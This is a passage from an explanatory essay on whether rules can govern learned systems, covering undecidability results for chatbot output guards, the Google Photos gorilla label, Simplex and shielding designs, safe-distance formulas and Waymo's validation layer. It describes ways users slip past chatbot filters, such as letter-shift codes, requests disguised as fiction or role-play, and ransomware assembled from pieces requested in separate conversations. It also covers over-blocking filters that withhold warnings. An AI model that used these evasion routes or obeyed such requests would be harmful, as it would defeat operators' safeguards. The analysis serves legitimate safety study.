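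Now take any computation C, such as a search for a number that may not exist, and put it at the start of a program:

```
run C, without touching any files
delete the customers' files
```

A program could run another program, C, and delete files if C stops, but do nothing harmful if C runs forever. A guard that correctly classified every program of this form as harmful or harmless would therefore show whether any given C stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every C.

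A guard can confirm that a program is harmful by running it in isolation until it tries to delete something. If the program hasn't tried yet, the run doesn't show whether it would do so later. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) illustrates this with a plan that boils a kettle only if a certain computation stops. The plan passed every trial run, from ten steps to a million, but according to the paper nobody can currently certify that the kettle will stay cold.

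The argument works for any policy that judges programs purely by what they do, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. This is a version of Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a guardrail placed between an AI agent and a computer. It adds that a finite blacklist can't even block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

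An operator can avoid the problem by allowing only programs that are certain to stop within a number of steps that the guard can calculate from their code. The guard can then run each program to the end in isolation and check what it does. A policy that forbids deleting files *within the first million steps* is also decidable, because the guard has to run the program for only that many steps, but a program could evade it by deleting files later.

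Amer and colleagues also consider text that causes harm through its reader. If the reader carries out every encoded instruction perfectly and has unlimited time and memory, no exact guard can separate the harmful messages from the harmless ones. People don't meet these conditions, and Amer and colleagues say the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

### Why watching can succeed where reading fails

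A monitor's task is easier than a guard's because it requires no prediction. Suppose a monitor watches the two-line program above and is set to block any attempt to delete a customer's file. It lets C run. If C stops, the program tries to delete the files and the monitor blocks the attempt. If C runs forever, the monitor never has to act. The monitor makes no error in either case, even though it could not have predicted whether C would stop.

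Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether the sequence of actions so far is forbidden. So a monitor can enforce rules about several actions together, such as a limit on the sum of an applicant's loans, by keeping a running total, provided the applicant doesn't borrow under another name.

The guarantee holds only if the operator defines the forbidden actions in terms that software can recognise, which is possible for transfers to new accounts but not for transfers to fraudsters. The monitor must also observe every action and be able to stop it. No theorem establishes whether the permission systems around AI agents do this in practice.

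An ordinary action can be harmful because of its content. An email, for example, may contain a program that deletes files. To enforce a policy about the email's text, the monitor has to judge that text before it is sent, so it has no advantage over a guard. The operator may still be able to put another monitor on the recipient's computer, where the deletion would take place. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), which presents machine-checked proofs about governing AI systems, makes the same distinction between controlling actions and judging content. Engineers can route every effect of a system through a checked boundary, but no algorithm can decide in general whether an output is correct.

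The theorem also treats stopping as harmless, which is reasonable for a bank transfer but not for a car on a motorway.

### Infinite errors and everyday errors

A guard can make infinitely many errors and still rarely make one in ordinary use, because the theorem counts the strings a guard gets wrong, regardless of how often they occur. Suppose a company lists enough of its chatbot's possible replies to cover 99 per cent of what customers will receive. A guard that passes only the permitted replies on this list never passes a forbidden one, and it wrongly blocks fewer than 1 per cent of replies. Amer and colleagues show that such a guard exists for every policy, including undecidable ones, and for any error rate above zero.

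But someone has to sort the list, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can sort every list correctly. The theorem doesn't set a minimum error rate, so finding out how often real filters fail requires measurement.

A low average is less reassuring when someone is trying to get past the guard. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected loss per use, which is the probability that the user is an attacker times the probability that the attack succeeds times the smallest loss a success can cause. If one user in a thousand is an attacker, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs at least $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use. This figure would stay the same even if the filter made no mistakes in a million harmless conversations.

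Real chatbots also stop at some maximum length, so they cannot emit every string and the theorem doesn't cover them. The number of possible replies is then finite, and a table listing the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. But nobody could build this table, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>143</sup> possible replies of 100 characters. For an undecidable policy, no single algorithm could produce a correct guard for every maximum length it might be given.

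This does not prove that exact guards are impractical for real systems. A phrase scanner handles all 10<sup>143</sup> replies without a table, and a particular system may have another shortcut. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* comes closer to showing a practical limit. It considers plans with a time limit, which makes every policy decidable because a checker can run each plan until the limit is reached. However, a checker that is always correct must run for almost the full time limit on at least one plan, so if agents may compute for a day, some plan will take about a day to check.

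Amer and colleagues sensibly conclude that if a policy forbids outputs by their meaning or effect, it should state the error rate the operator will tolerate, for what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. Operators can enforce "never output X" without error only for some values of X.

### Coded replies and cheap filters

Two other papers look for limits that hold when replies have a maximum length. Their conclusions are more pessimistic, and they need stronger assumptions.

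In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) also apply Rice's theorem to replies that contain programs, but concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers with limited memory. They therefore offer a second argument, based on codes. A user might ask a chatbot to replace every letter of its answer with the next one in the alphabet, so that "take two" becomes "ublf uxp". The reply looks like nonsense, but the user can decode it.

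The argument assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user asks for, and that a coded text counts as forbidden whenever its recipient can decode it into a forbidden text. Any reply might then be a forbidden text in some code. A guard without information about which codes the user knows must therefore classify all replies as forbidden or all as permitted.

This is compatible with the finding that an exact guard always exists for replies of limited length, because the two papers define policies differently. For Amer and colleagues a policy is a fixed set of strings, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues the same string can be forbidden for one reader and permitted for another. The second definition is closer to what most operators want, which is to keep the information from the user in any form. But the assumption about the model is strong. Glukhov and colleagues admit that existing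 language models, which often make mistakes in tasks such as arithmetic, may not satisfy it, but they think a model that can run code could. An operator can also forbid replies that don't look like ordinary language, which would stop "ublf uxp" but not a code made of innocent sentences.

Users can also assemble something forbidden from permitted parts. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who asks for the functions of a ransomware program in separate conversations, each function harmless by itself, and then combines them. A borrower could similarly try to get around a loan limit by taking out five small loans. The bank can add up the loans, but a chatbot company may have no way to connect the conversations.

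An exact filter might exist and still take too long to run. Most operators want a filter that needs much less computation than the model it protects, since otherwise they would be paying to run two large models. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. It makes a standard assumption from cryptography, that people can quickly seal a message so that nobody can open it without a long computation. It concludes that for some language models, no such filter can distinguish hostile prompts from innocent ones.

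They prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any language model, there is a second model with a similar running time, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs.

The theorems prove that such models exist, but they leave open whether any model on sale behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues concede that their examples may be contrived. Their general conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, therefore goes further than the theorems. They reply that weaknesses which once looked artificial have often turned into real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. Such cases are a good reason not to dismiss the result,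 but they don't show how likely the problem is. The result does show that an operator with a small filter around a large model cannot count on closing every gap just by designing the filter better.

### Does Gödel's theorem apply to chatbots?

The best-known claim of this kind comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Vassilev (2025) tries to extend Gödel's theorem to the rules around AI systems. The paper appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST announced that the proof shows there will always be a way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules.

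Vassilev treats guardrails as a finite set of rules and a prompt as any string of text. He models the guard as a checker that confirms a statement only if it has a proof. He argues that for any such checker there is a true statement it cannot confirm, and concludes that any policy will let some hostile prompts through. He then extends this conclusion to real systems, which limit the length of prompts.

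Some rules can't be broken by any prompt. One example is a rule that a chatbot must refuse all prompts. A more useful example is a rule that a bank's chatbot can only choose from 200 approved replies. An attacker may get it to choose the wrong reply, but no prompt can make it give one that isn't on the list.

The step in Vassilev's proof from an unprovable statement to a successful attack is weak. The statement is that every program that prints a certain prompt is longer than a certain number of bits. A guard does not need to establish this to work. A rule that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" does so whatever the length of the shortest program that could print each one. In one case of the proof for real systems, the statement is false, so the checker's failure to confirm it is no evidence that a hostile prompt has got through.

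Even where Gödel's theorem does apply, as in the policy on false arithmetic, it rules out only a guard that avoids both letting falsehoods through and blocking truths. The operator can still choose which error to accept. A guard that passes only the statements it can prove will never let a falsehood through, but it will block truths that it cannot prove. Other work on the limits of language models draws a weaker connection to the theorem. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) offers it as a historical analogy and says explicitly that its own results do not follow from it.

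Vassilev's practical advice is still sound, because the record of successful attacks justifies it without the proof. He points out that real systems accept prompts so long that no one could test every possible one, and that attackers can disguise a request as fiction, a poem or professional role-play. NIST recommends that operators keep searching for new attacks, update their rules when they find one, and prepare to recover quickly, so that breaking in eventually takes more resources than most attackers have.

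### A rule that works perfectly and misses its purpose

Operators can often make a rule decidable by choosing a wording that software can check. Suppose a company does not want its chatbot to advise people on doses of medicine. It writes a rule to withhold any reply in which the name of a medicine comes before a number of milligrams in the same sentence. An exact guard for this rule is easy to write. Here is how it treats four replies:

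| Reply | Under the rule | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| "Take ibuprofen, 400 mg, every six hours." | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Two of the small white tablets every six hours should do." | Passed | Blocked |
| "Paracetamol can damage the liver above 4,000 mg a day." | Blocked | Passed |
| "A pharmacist can tell you how much to take." | Passed | Passed |

The guard applied its rule correctly to all four replies, but two of the results are the opposite of what the company wanted. It let through the second reply, which gives dosing advice in different wording, and blocked the third, a warning that a customer about to take too much needs to see.

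Changing the rule's wording mostly replaces one error with another. If the company adds "two" and "tablets" to the rule, the rule will block the second reply, but also "Never take two tablets at once". If the company exempts sentences containing "damage", the rule will allow the warning, but also "Ibuprofen, 400 mg, won't damage your stomach".

The company cannot use the theorem to determine whether its real purpose is enforceable, because that purpose is not yet a definite set of strings. Somebody would first have to decide whether "most adults take two" counts as advice. Amer and colleagues observe that a policy becomes a well-defined set only when someone specifies it, and that how they specify it determines whether exact enforcement is possible. The company has specified a rule it can enforce exactly, so the errors are now in the rule's wording instead of in the guard. They are harder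 to find there because a test of whether the guard follows its rule will give a perfect score.

Amer and colleagues argue that withholding a warning or a remedy can itself cause harm, although companies often treat blocking too much as the safer mistake. The paracetamol warning shows how easily this could happen, though they don't claim to have found a filter that has caused such harm.

### The label that Google removed

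Google made a similar choice in 2015. That May it released Google Photos, which uses a learned classifier to label what is in people's pictures. A few weeks later Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, reported that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised. One of its engineers promised that the app would stop applying the label to groups of images and said the company was working on "longer-term fixes", according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*.

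More than two years later, Wired tested the app on 40,000 images containing animals and found that one of these fixes was to remove gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. According to an article archived in the AI Incident Database (2018), Google had blocked the tag for anything the algorithm identified as a gorilla, in case it labeled a Black person as one again. In *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018), MIT Technology Review judged that the company still hadn't properly fixed the problem.

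Google's block on certain labels is about as enforceable as a rule can be, because software only has to compare the classifier's label with a short list of words. Google presumably wanted the rule "never label a person as a gorilla", but to apply it the software would have to know whether there is a person in the picture, which is what the classifier had got wrong. The block doesn't need this knowledge. It kept the insult from appearing again, but people who photographed real gorillas at the zoo could no longer find the pictures by searching for them.

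Blocking the label was a defensible emergency measure, since the insult was far worse than a missing label. But the block did not change the classifier, so another product that used the same classifier without the block could have repeated the mistake. And as long as the app never shows the label, people outside Google can't tell whether the classifier has improved.

The emergency measure lasted at least eight years. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reported in May 2023 that the app still could not find them. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* gives the duration as "nearly a decade". Neither source shows how the app behaves in late 2026, because Google has since added Ask Photos, a search feature based on its Gemini language model. Android Authority's *Google Photos can finally remember how much you don't want to use* (2026) reports that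 users can switch between Ask Photos and the classic search. Nobody seems to have published a dated test of the gorilla label on the new search.

Google Photos still blocks certain words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) reported that both kinds of search block "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints", even where the drug is legal and users are only searching their own photographs. The rule presumably also blocks unrelated searches, such as a carpenter's search for "joints" in woodwork.

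## How can rules guarantee safety around a learned controller?

A controller is the module that moves a machine from one moment to the next. A rule layer around it cannot just block a bad command, because a moving car will keep moving. The layer needs a safe action to substitute, and has to switch to it while that action is still possible.

Engineers have found designs that are provably safe with any controller, good or bad. The proofs rely on assumptions about brakes, roads and other drivers, and the guarantee no longer holds if one of these is false. Because the proofs don't depend on how the learned module works inside, its opacity doesn't weaken them.

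### A simple controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind one such design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His later paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) illustrates it with sorting. A company has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that it has proved correct. It runs the fast program first, isolated from everything else. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and then checks that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that even a person could do the fast program's job.

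A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. Sha's method therefore checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. If it could, the command goes through.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a Simplex system as having three parts. The high-performance controller, which may be learned, needs no guarantees. The high-assurance controller keeps the machine safe, though it may perform less well. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the proposed commands, and switches between the two controllers.

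Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier. Its high-assurance controller can only brake, and braking at 4 m/s² stops the car in 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres. The decision module runs every tenth of a second, in which time the car covers 2 metres.

1. At 53 metres from the barrier, the learned controller proposes to keep going. The car would then be 51 metres away and could still stop, so the module allows it.
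2. At 51 metres, the learned controller proposes the same thing. The car would then be 49 metres away and could no longer stop, so the module rejects the command and the simple controller brakes.
3. The car stops 1 metre short of the barrier.

The decision module never had to judge whether driving on was sensible, or why the learned controller wanted to.

The Boeing 777 applies the same principle without machine learning. Its normal flight software is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the older 747. According to Sha, the normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

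The simple controller doesn't have to do the learned controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a robotaxi's fallback controller must be able to stop the car safely, but it doesn't need to navigate to the passenger's destination. However, engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

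For the guarantee to hold, Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for. The recovery calculation must also rest on correct assumptions about the physical world. In the example, it assumes that the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s² and that nothing appears in front of the barrier. If a lorry pulls out 30 metres ahead, a car that could have stopped for the barrier will hit the lorry.

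Cautious assumptions make the learned controller less useful. If the engineers can prove only that the brakes deliver 3 m/s², because the road might be wet, the calculated stopping distance rises to almost 67 metres, and the simple controller will take over about 17 metres earlier, even on a dry road. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this loss for mobile robots. They provide several high-assurance controllers and calculate during operation which states each one could recover from under the current conditions. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and when its main controller had learned by imitation.

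### Forbidding moves that leave no way out

A Simplex system relies on one prepared way of recovering. A shield is less restrictive, because it allows any action that leaves at least one way to stay safe. In reinforcement learning, software called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The agent needs protection even during training, because it tries bad actions to find out what they do. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for such agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

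For example, an agent might control a cart on a track that ends at a cliff. The track is divided into squares, and the cart's speed is the number of squares it moves per turn, up to three. Each turn, the agent can lower the speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The cart is travelling at speed 2, with three squares left before the edge.

| Action | New speed | Squares left | What can happen next |
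|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 2 | The cart can stop at once |
| Keep speed | 2 | 1 | The cart can slow to 1, use the last square, then stop |
| Speed up | 3 | 0 | Even slowing to 2 takes the cart over the edge |

None of these actions sends the cart over the edge this turn. A rule that only forbade driving off the cliff would therefore allow all three, and would have nothing left to allow on the next turn if the agent had sped up. A shield forbids speeding up now. To find such moves, a program works backwards from the accident:

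1. Mark every state in which the cart has gone over the edge.
2. Mark every state from which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

On this track, the second step first marks speed 2 with no squares left, and speed 3 with none or one. The next round adds speed 3 with two squares left, because slowing to 2 uses both squares and leaves the cart at speed 2 with none. Another round adds no more states. The shield then forbids every action that could lead to a marked state.

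When the environment is unpredictable, the shield must account for every outcome that could occur. Suppose the track is icy and a moving cart may slide one square too far. With three squares left, keeping speed 2 is no longer safe, because the cart would end the turn at speed 2 with at most one square left, and even if it then slowed to 1, it might travel two squares. The shield therefore permits only slowing down. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game against the environment, which the shield must be able to win even if the environment always makes the worst move the model allows.

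Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Opening the valve can add up to 2 litres a second, and to limit wear the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The program derived that limit from the description of the tank and the requirement that it never overflow, so nobody had to write it into a rule.

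Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with one of their shields never breaks the safety requirement, provided the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield forbids no more than it has to, given what its designers know. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, a violation could follow whatever the agent did afterwards.

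Both results depend on the model, which must include everything the environment might do that affects safety. If the engineers leave out the ice, the shield will let the cart keep its speed, and there may then be no safe action left. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because once the environment does something the model rules out, the construction treats the game as won and no longer requires the shield to forbid anything. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main drawback of their method, but think it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

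A shield can also hide what an agent has failed to learn. One version replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and gives the agent the reward for the safe action, so the agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe ones. Punishing the agent for unsafe proposals doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them, so the shield has to stay on after training. An operator who removes the shield because the agent has a spotless record may find that the agent still chooses unsafe actions.

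### What a shield costs in performance

In the 2017 experiments, agents with shields did at least as well as agents without them in simple simulations of robots, a car, a video game and the water tank, and they often learned faster. Later work has found that shields reduced performance in some environments.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a standard learning method with and without a shield. The shielded agent was safe throughout training, and in four small test worlds it ended with the highest possible reward or close to it. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent, but it took much longer in two worlds where the shortest route to the goal was too dangerous. The unshielded agent took that route, while the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way around lava.

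A shield can also reduce how much an agent has to learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents in a world where an adversary tries to catch them. Because the shield prevents capture, the agent can learn its task without also learning by trial and error how to escape.

Some shields tolerate a small probability of failure, because no action is perfectly safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) finds that these shields generally need a memory of what has happened so far. In many of its tests, shields without memory had to be considerably more restrictive to achieve the same safety. But the more permissive shields must solve an optimisation problem to check an action, which takes computing time.

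The loss of reward is harder to predict when the shield learns. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the model behind the shield from the agent's experience. This creates a trade-off between safety and learning, because an agent that never tries doubtful actions cannot learn which of them are safe. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned shield mostly improved on a rival safety method. In one simulated task, though, it reduced the measure of unsafe behaviour by 81.3 per cent and the reward by 39.1 per cent compared with that method. The paper attributes this caution to errors in the shield's predictions, which were largest in that task. Both agents were protected, so the figures don't show how much reward either lost by having protection at all.

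A shield seems to reduce performance only slightly when the safe way of doing a task is also a good way, and more when dangerous actions earn higher rewards. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds, so it would be unwise to expect the same percentages from a car.

### A formula for keeping a safe distance

A shield needs a model of everything relevant to safety, but a car's designers cannot list every state of a city. On a road, the model must also include what other drivers might do. If the designers assumed the worst of those drivers, the car could hardly drive anywhere, because on any wide motorway the surrounding cars could swerve into it and leave it no escape.

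Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, respond by limiting what a car must be ready for. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though it may still be in one. It turns five principles of careful driving into mathematics, including not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where visibility is limited.

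"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" seeks a proof of safety because test driving produces evidence so slowly. The paper suggests that society will demand no more than one fatal accident caused by a machine per billion hours of driving. Showing this through test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

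For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)
```

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's speed. The rear car has a response time ρ before it starts to brake, during which it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

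Take two cars at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Let the response time be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b 4 m/s² and B 8 m/s². In the worst case:

- During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is now moving at 21 m/s.
- To stop from 21 m/s, it needs another 21² ÷ 8 = 55.125 metres.
- The front car needs 20² ÷ 16 = 25 metres to stop.

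The gap must therefore be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about 40.4.

The rear car must also respond properly when the gap becomes too small. It may keep accelerating at up to a for the response time, but must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before setting off. The proof that it never hits the front car goes step by step. While the gap is safe, the cars haven't touched. When the gap becomes unsafe, the formula ensures that there is just enough room for the proper response, which ends with either a safe gap or a stationary car. The same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment.

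When several cars are nearby, the software calculates an acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the basic result with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, proving that the rules for driving in a lane prevent collisions in the paper's formal model.

The constants are assumptions about the world, and the gap depends heavily on them:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
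|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car can be sure of braking at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the rear car has allowed for only 8, the gap between them is 5 metres too short. Under the other worst-case assumptions, the rear car hits the front car at about 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h, even though it has obeyed its rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a car cannot know how good another car's brakes are, and that allowing for an instant stop would prevent normal traffic. They therefore propose that regulators set the constants. This seems right, since the choice between more risk and slower traffic affects everyone on the road and has little to do with engineering.

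The formula also needs the true gap and speeds, which a car has to get from its sensors and the modules that interpret them.

### Rules in an operating system

Some learned controllers run in systems that nobody can model adequately. One example is the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides such things as which program runs next and how much memory each one gets. Researchers have built learned modules that make some of these decisions better on average than hand-written code, but engineers hesitate to use them because one bad decision in the kernel can slow down the whole machine. According to Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, shields are hard to use there because an operating system is difficult to model, and the real system may not match the model.

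They propose guardrails that monitor results instead. Each consists of a property to check and an action to take if the property does not hold. The property can concern a module's inputs (whether they resemble its training data), its outputs (whether it has allocated more memory than exists) or the system's behaviour (whether a program has waited more than 100 milliseconds for its turn). The action can be to report the problem, retrain the module, replace it with the old code, or give some programs lower priority.

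The worked example is LinnOS, a learned module that predicts whether a storage device will be slow to answer a request. If it predicts a slow answer, the system sends the request to another device holding the same data. Sometimes the module wrongly predicts a quick answer, and the request has to wait. The guardrail checks the rate of these errors once a second. If the rate exceeds 5 per cent, it switches the module off and the system returns to its default behaviour. In a test, the average delay fell after the guardrail switched the module off.

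The guardrail's guarantee is much weaker than a shield's because it allows the first bad decisions and only limits how long they can continue. That is acceptable for a slow disk, where one late answer does little harm, but not near a cliff, where one bad decision can cause a fall. The published rule also does not turn the module back on, so someone has to decide when to trust it again.

Guardrails can also work against each other, as Saxena and colleagues warn. One might raise the priority of a program that has waited too long, which delays another program's disk requests. A second guardrail then lowers the first program's priority, so it has to wait again, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely. Each rule is easy to predict alone, but the operator also has to predict how they interact.

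### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, puts a separate check between its learned planner and the car. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described this "independent onboard validation layer" as "non-negotiable" for operating safely at scale. The layer examines every path the driving software proposes and is supposed to act as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

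Waymo contrasts this with pure end-to-end models, whose decisions it considers too hard to understand. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such models could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, because a demanding standard favours the company with the longest record.

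The layer sounds like a Simplex decision module, but Waymo also calls it "AI-based". It checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws using techniques that include reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". Some of these checks would not need learning. For example, to take a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 20 m/s, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 20² ÷ 50 = 8 m/s², and one line of code could reject the path if that is more than the tyres can provide. But to apply a law that requires drivers to give way to someone about to cross, the software has to judge what the person intends. Waymo has not published which checks are written rules and which are learned judgements. Where the judgement is learned, no proof like those for shields or safe distances applies, so the layer's reliability has to be measured.

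It is also unclear how independent the validation layer is of the planner, and the two may share some errors. Waymo's earlier post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* says that a single foundation model, a large model that Waymo adapts to several tasks, generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If that model fails to detect a cyclist, the planner may propose a path through the cyclist, and the validation layer may approve it. However, Waymo has several kinds of sensor, and the layer may use them in ways that the company hasn't described.

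The same post gives a good reason not to leave everything inside one network. Waymo's model also outputs explicit objects and road features, so a path can be checked while the car is driving. Checking a rule about the distance to a pedestrian requires identifying the pedestrian and estimating the distance, and a network that turns images directly into steering commands doesn't output that information.

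A company can go further and run a complete rule-based driving system in parallel with the learned one. This is a Simplex design with a more capable fallback, which could drive on to a safe place instead of braking in the lane. But somebody has to write the driving rules that the learned model was meant to make unnecessary, at least for the situations in which the fallback takes over. A selector must also decide which system to follow when they disagree. If both systems get their list of objects from the same detector and it misses an object, both will wrongly treat the road as empty.

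### What outsiders can check

Anyone with the training can check a published proof. Alshiekh and colleagues also released their code and input files, so others can repeat their experiments. To check a commercial car, outsiders would have to know which rules it runs, what constants those rules use, and whether the software follows them. The two Waymo posts give no figures for how often the validation layer intervenes, how many dangerous paths it misses, or how many harmless ones it rejects.

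Crash records cannot fill this gap. Waymo reports more than a ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, but this figure measures the planner and the layer together. Suppose a planner proposes a disastrous path once in a million miles, and the layer stops 99 per cent of them. The car will then have one disaster per 100 million miles. A car with a useless layer that stops none would have the same record if its planner proposed such a path only once in 100 million miles.

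Logs of rejected paths would help to tell the two apart. Running the same simulated trips with the layer on and off would also help, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one way of driving and not for another, because the second may confuse human drivers in a way that nobody has modelled. A car without its validation layer might well confuse drivers in this way.

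Outsiders can measure some behaviour directly, such as how closely one car follows another. But they cannot tell whether the car is breaking a distance rule without knowing the constants its designers used. A car following at 25 metres and 20 m/s is 15 metres too close under the constants in the first calculation, but has 3 metres to spare if its designers assume that it can brake at 6 m/s². If a regulator published the constants, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, a roadside camera could catch a car that stayed too close without braking.

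## What happens when a rule relies on a learned module's perception?

The bank's rule about debts takes its figures from an application form. A car's rules need facts about the road, such as how fast the car in front is going or whether a bus has its stop arm out. The software usually gets these facts from learned modules that interpret sensor data. If a module's output is wrong about whether a rule's trigger condition holds, the software can follow the rule correctly and the car will still do the wrong thing.

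### One wrong speed

The safe-distance formula required a gap of 40.4 metres between two cars travelling at 20 m/s. Suppose the front car is travelling at 15 m/s, but the perception module reports 20. The front car can now stop in 15² ÷ 16 = 14.1 metres instead of 25. That leaves the rear car less room, so the gap should be 51.3 metres. The software still calculates 40.4 and accepts a gap that is almost 11 metres too short. If the front car then brakes at the full 8 m/s², and the rear car does no more than the rule requires, they collide at about 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h.

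| True speed of the front car | What the module reports | Gap the rule demands | Gap the rear car needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 40.4 m |
| 15 m/s | 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 51.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 51.3 m | 40.4 m |
| 15 m/s | No car | None | 51.3 m |

Reporting too low a speed for the front car only wastes road space. Engineers can therefore guard against errors of up to 5 m/s by subtracting 5 m/s from every reported speed, which adds about 11 metres to the gap here. This margin doesn't help when the module misses the front car altogether, because the software calculates a gap only for cars the module has detected. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer cars, but it would also report more cars that aren't there, and braking hard for one of those can cause a rear-end collision.

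### A simple law with a difficult trigger

American school buses stop in the street with red lights flashing and a stop sign extended on an arm, so children can get on and off and cross the road. All 50 states require drivers to stop for them, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, notes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that Texas law also requires drivers to remain stopped.

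The rule that a car must stay stopped while a school bus shows its signals takes one line to write. To apply it, the software has to recognise a school bus from any side, tell its flashing red lights from other lights, and notice whether the arm is out. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman adds that a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post, where a driver stops and then goes on. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, expects end-to-end learning to have trouble with fairly rare situations that have their own rules. He doesn't claim that this caused the school-bus incidents involving Waymo's taxis.

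### Atlanta and Austin

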